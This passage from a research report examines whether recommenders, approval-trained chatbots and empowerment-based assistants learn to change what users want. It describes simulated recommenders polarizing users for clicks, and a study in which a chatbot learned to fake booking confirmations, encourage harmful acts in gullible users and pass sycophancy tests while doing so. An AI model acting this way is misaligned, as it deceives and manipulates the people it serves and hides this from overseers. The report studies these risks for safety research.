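These probabilities change only when a user sees an article from the other side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies which found that exposure to opposing political views on social media can increase polarization. They capped the probabilities at 0.75 so that no user would click on everything from their own side.

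The simulations used Q-learning without a neural network to train the recommender, because this version provably converges toward the best policy. A recommender with a neural network might have settled on a harmless policy only because it failed to find a more rewarding one.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the episode it mostly recommended left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with more extreme users who had not appeared in training.

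A rough calculation shows how this can increase clicks. A recommender that shows the moderate left user 30 left-wing articles can expect 9 clicks if the user never changes. Suppose it first shows 8 right-wing articles instead, and these raise the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles to 0.75. It can then expect 0.8 clicks from those 8 articles and 16.5 from 22 left-wing articles, or 17.3 in total. (These figures are this report's own, and the assumption that 8 articles are enough is only illustrative.) Polarizing the user early leaves more time to benefit from the higher click rate.

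The centrist user was the exception, and the recommender mostly showed this user the content they already preferred. The simulation has no rule that polarizes centrists, so the recommender could not gain by influencing them. This is good evidence that the polarizing phase was a response to the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained recommender with a random one and a simple baseline, but not with the version in their second definition, which is trained on users who never change. Still, it is hard to see why a recommender trained on such users would identify someone as left-wing and then show them a run of right-wing articles.

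The baseline, which didn't exploit tampering, made random recommendations for the first third of the episode and then kept to whichever source had earned the most per article. It earned similar rewards to the trained recommender. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly converged on a tampering policy anyway.

It also suggests that the gain from deliberate tampering was small. But the baseline polarizes people too, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of tampering. On average, about 3.3 of its ten random articles come from the side opposed to a left-wing or right-wing user, and each tends to polarize the user under the simulation's rule (own arithmetic). The baseline's influence is accidental, since it would behave the same way if users never changed, but it still benefits from the later clicks.

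### Estimating the shift and penalizing it

A designer can't see a user's opinions, and may not want to deploy a recommender just to find out how it changes them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to predict the change beforehand and train the recommender to avoid it.

The simulations represent a user's preferences as a direction on a circle, and each article as another direction. The closer the two are, the more the user enjoys the article. At each step the user sees a selection of articles and picks one, usually one close to their preferences. Their preferences then shift according to a model adapted from economics, in which people partly choose their preferences. Users expect future selections to resemble the current one, and tend to adopt preferences that would let them enjoy what they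 expect to see.

The simulated users start with similar preferences, at around 130 degrees. By design, they choose more consistently when their preferences are in one of two regions, around 80 and 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from users whose choices are less random, so it has an incentive to move their preferences into those regions.

The designer in this experiment doesn't know how preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the user's next preferences. They trained it on 7,500 recorded sequences of ten selections and choices, collected under a mixture of earlier recommenders, and assumed a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The network's predictions on new sequences were almost as accurate as those of a method that knew the true dynamics. It could also predict how preferences would develop under a random recommender, which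 it had not been trained on.

To judge whether a predicted change in preferences is bad, Carroll and colleagues compare it with two "safe shifts", changes they consider unlikely to do much harm. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur with a random recommender, which they call the *natural preference shift* and use as a rough approximation of having no recommender. They then estimate how much value the user's chosen articles would have had if the user's preferences had followed one of these safe shifts. If the articles are valuable only by the preferences the recommender induced, their value will be much lower under the safe shift than under the induced preferences.

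The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three quantities: engagement under the user's current preferences, the value of the same articles under the user's initial preferences, and their value under the preferences the user would have had with random recommendations. The table gives the totals when training and evaluation both had access to the true user dynamics. "Long-horizon" recommenders maximize engagement over the whole sequence, and "myopic" ones maximize it at each step.

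| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users far from their starting point and concentrating them in one region. The articles users ended up choosing were worth almost nothing by their initial preferences. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both safe courses, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent (own arithmetic). Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

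The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, though less. An earlier version of the work, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), also warned that making a system myopic doesn't prevent systematic, undesirable shifts.

The penalized recommender was trained to maximize this sum, so its higher score is expected. In a harder test, the designer has only the learned model of users. Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders on users simulated by that model, then evaluated them on the true simulated users. The penalized recommender scored 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The learned model ranked them in the right order, but it estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure.

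The penalty also discourages good changes that neither baseline includes, a drawback it shares with the initial-wants and natural-shifts objectives. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution.

### The incentive without reward inference

The simulations in the first two studies support the previous section's argument that the incentive to change people doesn't require reward inference (this report's conclusion). Krueger and colleagues scored their learners on prediction error, accuracy or the payoffs of a simple game, and two of their three environments contain no people. Kasirzadeh and Evans scored theirs on clicks. Yet in each environment, some learners improved their scores by changing the conditions they would later face. In the news and politics simulations, those conditions included the interests of simulated users.

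These recommenders arguably infer preferences implicitly. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a record of clicks contains an implicit estimate of the user's interests, and their trained recommender used its records to tell left-wing from right-wing users. But this information only helped it choose *how* to influence each user. It had an incentive to influence them because it was scored on clicks, and polarized users click more. Without records to tell users apart, it might have tampered less effectively, but polarized users would still have raised its score.

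The remedy in the third study relies on estimating preferences. Carroll and colleagues can penalize a shift in users' preferences only because they model what users prefer now, what they preferred before, and what they would otherwise have come to prefer. A designer who refuses to model preferences at all cannot detect and discourage changes to them in this way (this report's inference).

### The users were built by hand

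One objection to these simulations is that the researchers wrote the rules by which their simulated users change. Krueger and colleagues say that shift occurs "by construction" in their news environment, which they call an extremely crude representation of reality. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their polarization rule as greatly simplified. Carroll and colleagues learned their user model from data, but the data came from simulated users whose behaviour they had specified. They also chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change what users want, and they note that not every real setting will have this property.

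The two simulations use conflicting rules for how articles change users' interests. In the news simulation, showing someone an article makes them more interested in that kind of article. In the politics simulation, showing left-wing users a right-wing article makes them more interested in left-wing ones. The sequence that Q-learning found depends on this reaction. If seeing right-wing articles made left-wing users like them more, the middle phase would no longer increase these users' interest in the left-wing articles that follow (this report's observation). We therefore can't tell from the simulations which tactics to expect from a real recommender.

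The simulations support the claim that standard algorithms can learn to change users if users can change in ways that make them more rewarding and the training method takes later rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues add that this can happen even when the designer thought the method ignored later rewards. These results don't establish whether real users change in such ways. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that simulations can explore hypothetical cases but rely on assumptions that may not hold outside them. It adds that experiments on real platforms avoid this problem but are usually short, hard to scale, and constrained by the platforms' policies.

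### Experiments on real feeds

Research on real platforms gives mixed results. Facebook (2021) reported from its own research that, for certain kinds of user behaviour, a recommender can amplify users' preferences. During the 2020 US election, a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, run by academics in cooperation with the platforms' owner, Meta, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes related experiments that reduced people's exposure to politically like-minded sources. Polarized and extreme attitudes didn't fall as expected, though the review notes that the experimental conditions differed from the platforms' normal operation.

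Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found an effect by testing what happened when the algorithm was switched on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X, formerly Twitter, to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, without the company's involvement. The main sample had 4,965 people. The researchers could test both changes because about a quarter of the people they recruited had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

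Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one became more engaged and more conservative on several questions. Of those who switched, 25 percent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41 percent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Party identification and hostility toward the other party did not change measurably.

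Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Those who had switched it on were more likely to follow conservative political activists, and even their chronological feeds then contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the comparison group's. This could also explain the results of the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which only switched the algorithm off. However, Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that unmeasured differences between people who choose different feeds contributed to the asymmetry.

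Carroll and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Earlier recommenders have influenced the users in any historical dataset, so a prediction that starts from those users' current preferences can miss changes that have already happened. The researchers therefore also developed a way to estimate a user's initial preferences from later behaviour and simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the beginning.

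The X experiment shows that a deployed feed algorithm can change some political attitudes, including which policies people consider most important. It doesn't show that the algorithm changed them because doing so increased engagement. The algorithm promoted posts with far more likes, reposts and comments, and showed more conservative content and fewer posts from news organizations. The change in attitudes could be a side effect of selecting posts that get an immediate response. Gauthier and colleagues also warn that their results are specific to one platform and period, and that most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

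To establish user tampering as Kasirzadeh and Evans define it, an experiment would have to compare two recommenders trained on the same goal, only one of which could learn from its long-term effects on users. The field experiments described here compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, or changed the mix of sources people saw. They measured how a feed influenced its users but did not test whether training had rewarded that influence.

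## Language models trained on human approval

Of the AI systems in wide use, chatbots are the most similar to the reward-inferring assistant. Developers first train a language model on a lot of text. They then collect people's judgments of its responses, train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgments, and train the first model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers can also train directly on feedback from a chatbot's users, such as a thumbs-up. In both cases the score depends on how a person reacts, so a chatbot might raise it by changing the person, as some recommenders did with simulated users.

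### Ratings, beliefs and wants

Suppose a chatbot takes orders from the coffee drinker in the earlier example and earns a point for each thumbs-up. When the coffee machine breaks down, it could still earn the point in several ways (an example made up for this report):

- It could praise the person's excellent taste in coffee. The *rating* goes up, but the person still wants coffee and knows there isn't any.
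- It could claim that the coffee is on its way. The person now has a false *belief*, but still wants coffee.
- It could talk the person into having tea. What the person *wants* has changed.

A system tampers with preferences only if it changes what someone wants, and does so because the change raises the score. Changing a belief can also change a want, as when someone stops wanting coffee after coming to believe that it is bad for them. Carroll and colleagues' parameter θ covers both beliefs and wants, so their analysis doesn't need to separate them. But a study that finds a change in ratings or beliefs doesn't, by that alone, show that wants have changed.

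### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to manipulate people for better ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play its users. In each round, they collected conversations, made the responses with the best ratings more likely and those with the worst ratings less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model. They used four settings:

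- In *therapy talk*, users want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approve of a chatbot that supports them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In *political questions*, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.
- In *booking assistance*, the booking tool fails, but users can't see this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the trip was such a good idea.
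- In *action advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it enjoy it, and may then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In therapy talk and political questions, the model endorsed desires and opinions that users already had, so only the rating had to change. The false booking confirmation worked by changing a belief. Discouraging the trip comes closer to preference tampering, because it replaces a desire the model can't satisfy with one it can, much like turning a coffee drinker to tea. Action advice resembles the case of Bob, who came to value conspiracy theories after exposure to them. These comparisons are this report's own. Williams and colleagues measured messages, ratings and simulated actions,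 but not what anyone wanted.

Another experiment in the same study tested what happens when only some users are "gameable", meaning that harmful responses can win their approval. In the therapy setting, background details suggested that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while treating the rest appropriately. It did so even when the background details didn't mention gullibility, because other differences were enough to tell the two groups apart. Like the recommender that distinguished left-wing from right-wing users, it chose its tactics based on information about each user.

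This targeting also made the problem hard to detect. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers had a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning, the reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added examples from safety training, which did little to prevent the harmful behaviour even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The examples also improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking. To us, this looks like a shift from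 trying to change what users believed to trying to change what they wanted.

The experiment shows that models trained with a standard method can learn manipulative ways to raise their ratings, at least when simulated users reward them. The models were small by today's standards, though the researchers found similar behaviour in a model with 27 billion parameters. Training mostly optimized over one or two turns of conversation. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to make the harmful behaviour noticeably worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which RLHF led models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right, so training selected for changing the evaluators' beliefs.

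### Why approval can favour agreement

Researchers have most often studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users when the facts don't warrant it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can strengthen it. In an idealized version of RLHF, the trained model's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x* is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)),

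where π₀ is the original model's probability, r is the learned reward, and β is how strongly training pursues that reward. They prove that training makes a model agree with a false claim more often exactly when, among the original model's responses, agreement is positively correlated with the weight exp(β r).

For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction. Training raises the rate of agreement to about 40 percent at β = 1 and 65 percent at β = 2. If corrections score one point more instead, the rate at β = 1 falls to about 8 percent. (These resulting rates were calculated for this report.) If the model never agrees with the claim before training, training has no agreement to amplify.

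Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest.

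However, human raters don't always prefer flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of human judgments and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and was often largest when the user was right. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in a dataset of votes by users of an open website, but −2.3 in one that sampled annotators from five countries.

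These results are compatible with those of Shapira and colleagues, because raters can favour correction on most questions while training still amplifies agreement on the rest (this report's inference). The results also suggest that developers can weaken the incentive by choosing whose judgments to collect and on which questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models that had already been trained, inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

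Sycophancy has also caused problems in deployed systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). According to OpenAI reports cited by Shapira and colleagues, this happened because developers had given too much weight to short-term preference signals.

A sycophantic system fits its response to the person, so it can get a higher rating without changing what they want, though it may change their beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people who talked to sycophantic chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes, yet rated the responses as better. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) also reports that users preferred unconditional validation,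 and warns that this preference could encourage developers to build sycophantic systems.

### What changes over weeks of use

Two longer experiments came closer to measuring what people want. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,364 US adults. Some discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks, while a control group had no chatbot.

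People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference in whom people wanted to ask for advice is a modest change in what they want.

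In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three styles, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The same behaviour therefore wins approval and changes what people want. But these people preferred sycophancy after a few minutes, before weeks of use could have changed whom they turned to for advice. The shift in advice-seeking could thus be a side effect of behaviour that wins approval anyway (this report's inference). The sycophancy in this experiment also came from instructions that Ibrahim and colleagues gave the chatbot, not from training.

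In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a clearer change. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. They set the degree of warmth by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

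By the end, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions rated their intention to seek AI companionship about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to the colder versions. In a parallel experiment with only one conversation, the version people talked to made no detectable difference a month later. Yet people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time, and the advantage of these versions over the colder ones shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth.

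Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking". Whether such a change would raise a chatbot's score depends on what the score measures (this report's inference). People rated conversations as less engaging as their desire for companionship grew, so that desire brought no visible gain on a score based on those ratings. It could still greatly raise a score based on how often people return. Kirk and colleagues did not train the chatbot on either score, so their experiment can't show which changes training would select for.

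### Loss of autonomy in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from ordinary use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for *situational disempowerment*, which occurs when people's beliefs become inaccurate, their value judgments stop reflecting their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. This differs from a loss of empowerment measured in bits, because someone can keep every option and still be disempowered in this sense.

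Another language model classified the conversations, mostly by their potential for such harm. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe problem, at 0.076 percent of conversations, and usually arose when the chatbot validated what a user already thought. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 percent for actions. For example, some users sent romantic messages that the chatbot had written, then regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

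Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in this sample in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, the category closest to a change in wants. But they relied on signs such as regret within a single conversation, and successful preference tampering may leave no regret. Alice, for example, ends up sincerely satisfied with her fast food. Their method would therefore tend to miss such tampering (this report's inference).

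In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. The share was well below average when users' actions or value judgments had been distorted, partly because the signs of such distortion often include regret. Training on raw ratings could therefore reward a chatbot for distorting users' beliefs.

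Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, then used a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to pick the best of up to 32 responses to each prompt. Picking from more responses did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, so on these prompts the reward model gave little incentive either to disempower people or to avoid doing so.

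### Persuasion on instruction

A chatbot can act on an incentive to change people only if it is able to. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this ability in 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint that has since been revised. AI systems changed people's agreement with UK policy positions by 4.6 points more, on a 100-point scale, than debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. In another experiment, an AI system raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. The AI lost its advantage over the best human group when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths.

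The researchers told the AI systems to persuade people, so the results don't show whether a system would do so to raise its own score. Agreement with a policy also depends on both what someone wants and what they believe the policy will do, so the measured change was a mixture of the two. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new decision about donating was undetectable after about four and a half months.

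When an AI's influence on someone fades, the system has less time to benefit from it, so the reward for changing that person is smaller. But these participants had talked to the AI only briefly. A chatbot that someone uses every day could keep renewing its influence (this report's inference).

### The missing experiment

Chatbots trained on approval do sometimes raise their ratings at users' expense, by flattering or misleading them. None of the studies described here measured a lasting change in people's wants that arose because training rewarded it. Williams and colleagues used training that selected for manipulation, but they did not test it on real users or measure wants. Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues measured something like wants in real people, but they chose the chatbot's behaviour themselves instead of letting training select it, and they did not follow participants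 after the experiment to see whether the change lasted.

As with recommenders, a direct test would compare two systems, only one of which could gain by changing its users, and measure what those users want months after they stop using the chatbots (this report's proposal). Williams and colleagues say that even their simpler experiment would be very costly to run on real people, because it requires repeatedly deploying and retraining the model, and that it could be unethical in settings like theirs.

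## The case that empowerment escapes, and where it first fails

Recommenders and chatbots can gain by changing people because their scores depend on how people later react. Premise (3) of the argument for empowerment is that an empowerment score does not depend on what a person wants. For capacity-based empowerment, this is true of the score for any single situation but not of the assistant's total score over time, because a person's wants help determine which situations they end up in.

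### A measure of what someone could do

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the measure as a guide for a creature's own behaviour and evolution, not for assistants. They wanted one quantity that would apply to any creature, so that designers would not need to write a new goal for each task. Several more specific goals seemed to them alike in that each lets a creature do more. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move around and reproduce, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

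Simply counting the available actions would not work, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. Klyubin and colleagues therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The creature sends a signal by acting, and the later state of its sensors is the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the largest amount of information that the later state could carry about the action. In the notation used earlier, the capacity-based empowerment of a situation *s* is

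C(s) = max over p(a) of the average of log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)],

where p(a) is a distribution over actions and the two probabilities are those of the lamp example, now for a person who starts in situation *s*. The action can also be a sequence of several actions, with s′ as the state at the end. If every action has a certain result, C(s) is simply log₂ of the number of different results.

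Capacity is a maximum over all the ways the sender could choose its actions, so it depends only on the channel and not on the sender's real habits. Klyubin and colleagues describe the sender as an agent with "free will" that could carry out any sequence of actions. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) likewise stress that the measure concerns an agent's potential actions, and that the distribution of actions that achieves the maximum differs from the one the agent follows.

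### Turning the measure into an assistant's objective

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses the measure to train assistants and illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors, A to D, and a person who wants to go through one of them. If the robot tries to guess which door the person wants, it may open the wrong one. If it raises the person's empowerment instead, it opens B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

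The assistant is trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward in each situation is

R = R_original + c · C(s),

where R_original covers things that do not depend on the person's particular goal, such as avoiding collisions. The weight *c* sets how much the person's empowerment counts. Training maximizes the discounted sum of this reward over all the situations that the person and the assistant pass through.

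Calculating the true capacity is slow, especially when states vary continuously. For a simulated moon lander that a person and an assistant fly together, Du and colleagues therefore used a *variance proxy*. From each state, the computer simulates ten short flights with random actions and calculates the variance of the lander's final positions, so a state scores higher when the flights end farther apart. The method adapts an earlier one from Salge and colleagues, which counted the distinct states that simulated runs reached. On a pendulum whose empowerment was already known, the proxy was correctly highest when the pendulum was upright.

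The proxy assumes that noise is weak and about equally strong everywhere. Without that assumption, it can mistake chance for control. A lamp that flickers on and off at random has the same variance as one that a person switches at random, 0.25 if "off" is 0 and "on" is 1, though the person has 0 bits of influence over the first lamp and 1 bit over the second. The proxy also measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Two equally likely positions at −10 and 10 have a variance of 100 and give 1 bit, whereas eight equally likely positions from 1 to 8 have a variance of 5.25 and give 3 bits. (These comparisons were calculated for this report.)

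Even with these errors, the score does not depend on what the person wants. The simulated actions are random, so a given state of the lander has the same variance whether the pilot wants to land on the left or the right.

### Why converting the coffee drinker gains nothing

The escape argument is easiest to see with the coffee drinker, whose requests succeed 9 times in 10 for tea and 5 times in 10 for coffee. Suppose a failed request leaves the person with no drink. The person can then ask for tea or coffee, and the outcome is tea, coffee or nothing. The mutual information between request and outcome reaches its maximum of about 0.81 bits when the person asks for tea about 47 percent of the time (own calculation).

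Capacity depends only on the success rates, so nobody has to order drinks in these proportions. A person who asks for coffee every morning has the same capacity, 0.81 bits, as one who asks only for tea. An assistant scored on capacity therefore gains nothing by turning the coffee drinker to tea, whereas one scored on current wants gained 0.4. It also gains nothing by keeping the person on coffee, so it avoids the lock-in that arises when an assistant is scored on someone's initial wants. It can raise its score by improving the drinks service. If it could repair the machine so that coffee also arrived 9 times in 10, the score would rise to 0.90 bits.

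A causal influence diagram for this single decision contains two separate paths:

assistant's action → what the person's requests could bring about → score

assistant's action → what the person wants → what the person requests

The second path never reaches the score. By Everitt and colleagues' theorem, a diagram with this structure doesn't admit an instrumental control incentive on what the person wants, whatever numbers are assigned to it. This is a much stronger result than a low measured rate of manipulation, because it also covers assistants that are extremely good at persuasion. It assumes that the measured outcomes lie outside the person's mind, an assumption dropped in "Whether the person's mind counts as part of the world being controlled".

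Because empowerment doesn't depend on what a person wants, an assistant that maximizes it can leave them unable to get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person who has three steps in which to act and may hold any of four goals. One robot policy blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven irrelevant switches, or do nothing, at each step. That makes eight possibilities per step, so the capacity over three steps is 9 bits. The other policy freezes the switches and lets the person reach whichever goal they have. They can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and a capacity of 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity would choose the first policy.

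The assistant fails to help here, but it has no incentive to change the person. It has no reason to make them fond of switches, because the 9 bits are there whether or not they ever touch one. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power would favour the second policy, because only attainable goals add to it.

### Where the person goes next

The argument so far concerns one situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their own comparisons hold only for scores at one fixed state, and that an objective in actual use would add up the scores of the states the robot's policy visits, which can change the result. Du and colleagues' objective does add them up. Leaving aside R_original and the weight *c*, the assistant's expected score is

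the sum over times *t* of γᵗ × the sum over situations *s* of Pr(the person is in *s* at time *t*) × C(s).

A person's wants play no part in C(s), but they affect the probability that multiplies it, because people go where they want to go. Du and colleagues include this influence in their formal model but don't give it a separate variable. Their assistant does not know how the person chooses actions, so they treat the person's moves, such as walking toward a goal, as part of the environment's transition rule.

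In an example made up for this report, a person is deciding whether to settle down by taking over a family farm. In each period, they could reach 2 different outcomes on the farm, where animals need feeding every day, or 8 if they stay free. Those options score 1 bit and 3 bits. If the decision is permanent and the assistant's discount factor is 0.9, a constant score of 1 bit per period adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10 bits, and 3 bits per period adds up to 30.

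If the person's present wants make them 80 percent likely to settle, the assistant expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 bits. If it can lower that chance to 20 percent by persuading them, it expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 bits. The capacity of each way of life is unchanged, so the assistant gains the extra 12 bits by changing what the person wants, which is preference tampering.

The gain is the drop in the probability of settling times the difference in bits per period, divided by 1 − γ. Here, with γ = 0.9, that is 0.6 × 2 / 0.1 = 12 bits. With γ = 0.99 the gain would be 120 bits, and with γ = 0.5 it would be 2.4. As with the coffee drinker and the recommenders, an assistant that looks further ahead has more reason to spend time on persuasion.

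The diagram now has a path that the single decision lacked:

assistant's action → what the person wants → what the person does → later situation → score

Premise (3) is therefore false for an assistant that collects an empowerment score over time, so conclusion (4), that the assistant has no incentive to change what people want, no longer follows. Kasirzadeh and Evans found the same kind of path in recommenders, with a later click in place of a later situation. To exploit this path, a trial-and-error learner only needs to find that certain conversations are usually followed by high-scoring situations.

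The two kinds of assistant have incentives to change wants in different directions, though. A reward-inferring assistant scored on satisfying people's current wants gains by moving them toward wants that are easy to satisfy. If farm life satisfied the people who wanted it 9 times in 10, and a free life satisfied the people who wanted that only 5 times in 10, this assistant would encourage the person to settle on the farm. The capacity-based assistant would discourage settling, however satisfying the farm would be. It favours wants that keep people in situations with many possible outcomes, such as a preference for renting over buying or for short contracts over long ones.

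In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this calculation shows that the incentive is *present*. Reinforcement learning with a high discount factor could also *reveal* it. The calculation gives no evidence that any existing empowerment assistant *pursues* it.

Empowerment was originally a goal that an agent pursued for itself, which explains why the problem appears when an assistant pursues it for someone else. According to Klyubin and colleagues, one of the two ways an agent can maximize its own empowerment is to move to the parts of the world where empowerment is highest. An agent that does this for itself chooses where it goes. But an assistant scored on someone else's empowerment scores higher when that person moves to such a place, whether or not they wanted to (this report's inference).

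### Goals that close off options

Some goals reduce a person's empowerment, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes this as perhaps the main risk of empowerment assistants. Its example is a family that chooses to have a child. The family will have far fewer options for its holidays, yet nobody wants an assistant to stop families from having children. The paper trains its assistant on effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behaviour, but it also adds up scores over time. It says explicitly that the assistant should act now to help the person reach states where they will have high empowerment later, rather than be greedy at each step. That foresight is often a reason to trust the assistant, but here it counts against having a child, because the parents would have fewer options later.

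Du and colleagues saw this problem in the moon lander. A larger weight *c* generally made their assistant focus on keeping the craft stable, which helps a pilot who is struggling to control it. When the weight was too large, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, sometimes preventing a landing. We infer that this probably happened because the craft can go in many directions while hovering but not after landing, so the assistant loses part of its score when the pilot succeeds.

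They have also acknowledged that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can go wrong when a person has to lose some of it to reach a goal, such as one inside a tunnel. Suppose a person can move in any of four directions or stand still at each step. In the open they can reach five positions, which gives 2.32 bits. In a tunnel one square wide they can reach three, or 1.58 bits, and at its dead end only two, or 1 bit. If the person wants to stay at the dead end, the assistant scores 1.32 bits less per step than it would in the open, or about 13 bits less in total at a discount factor of 0.9 (own arithmetic).

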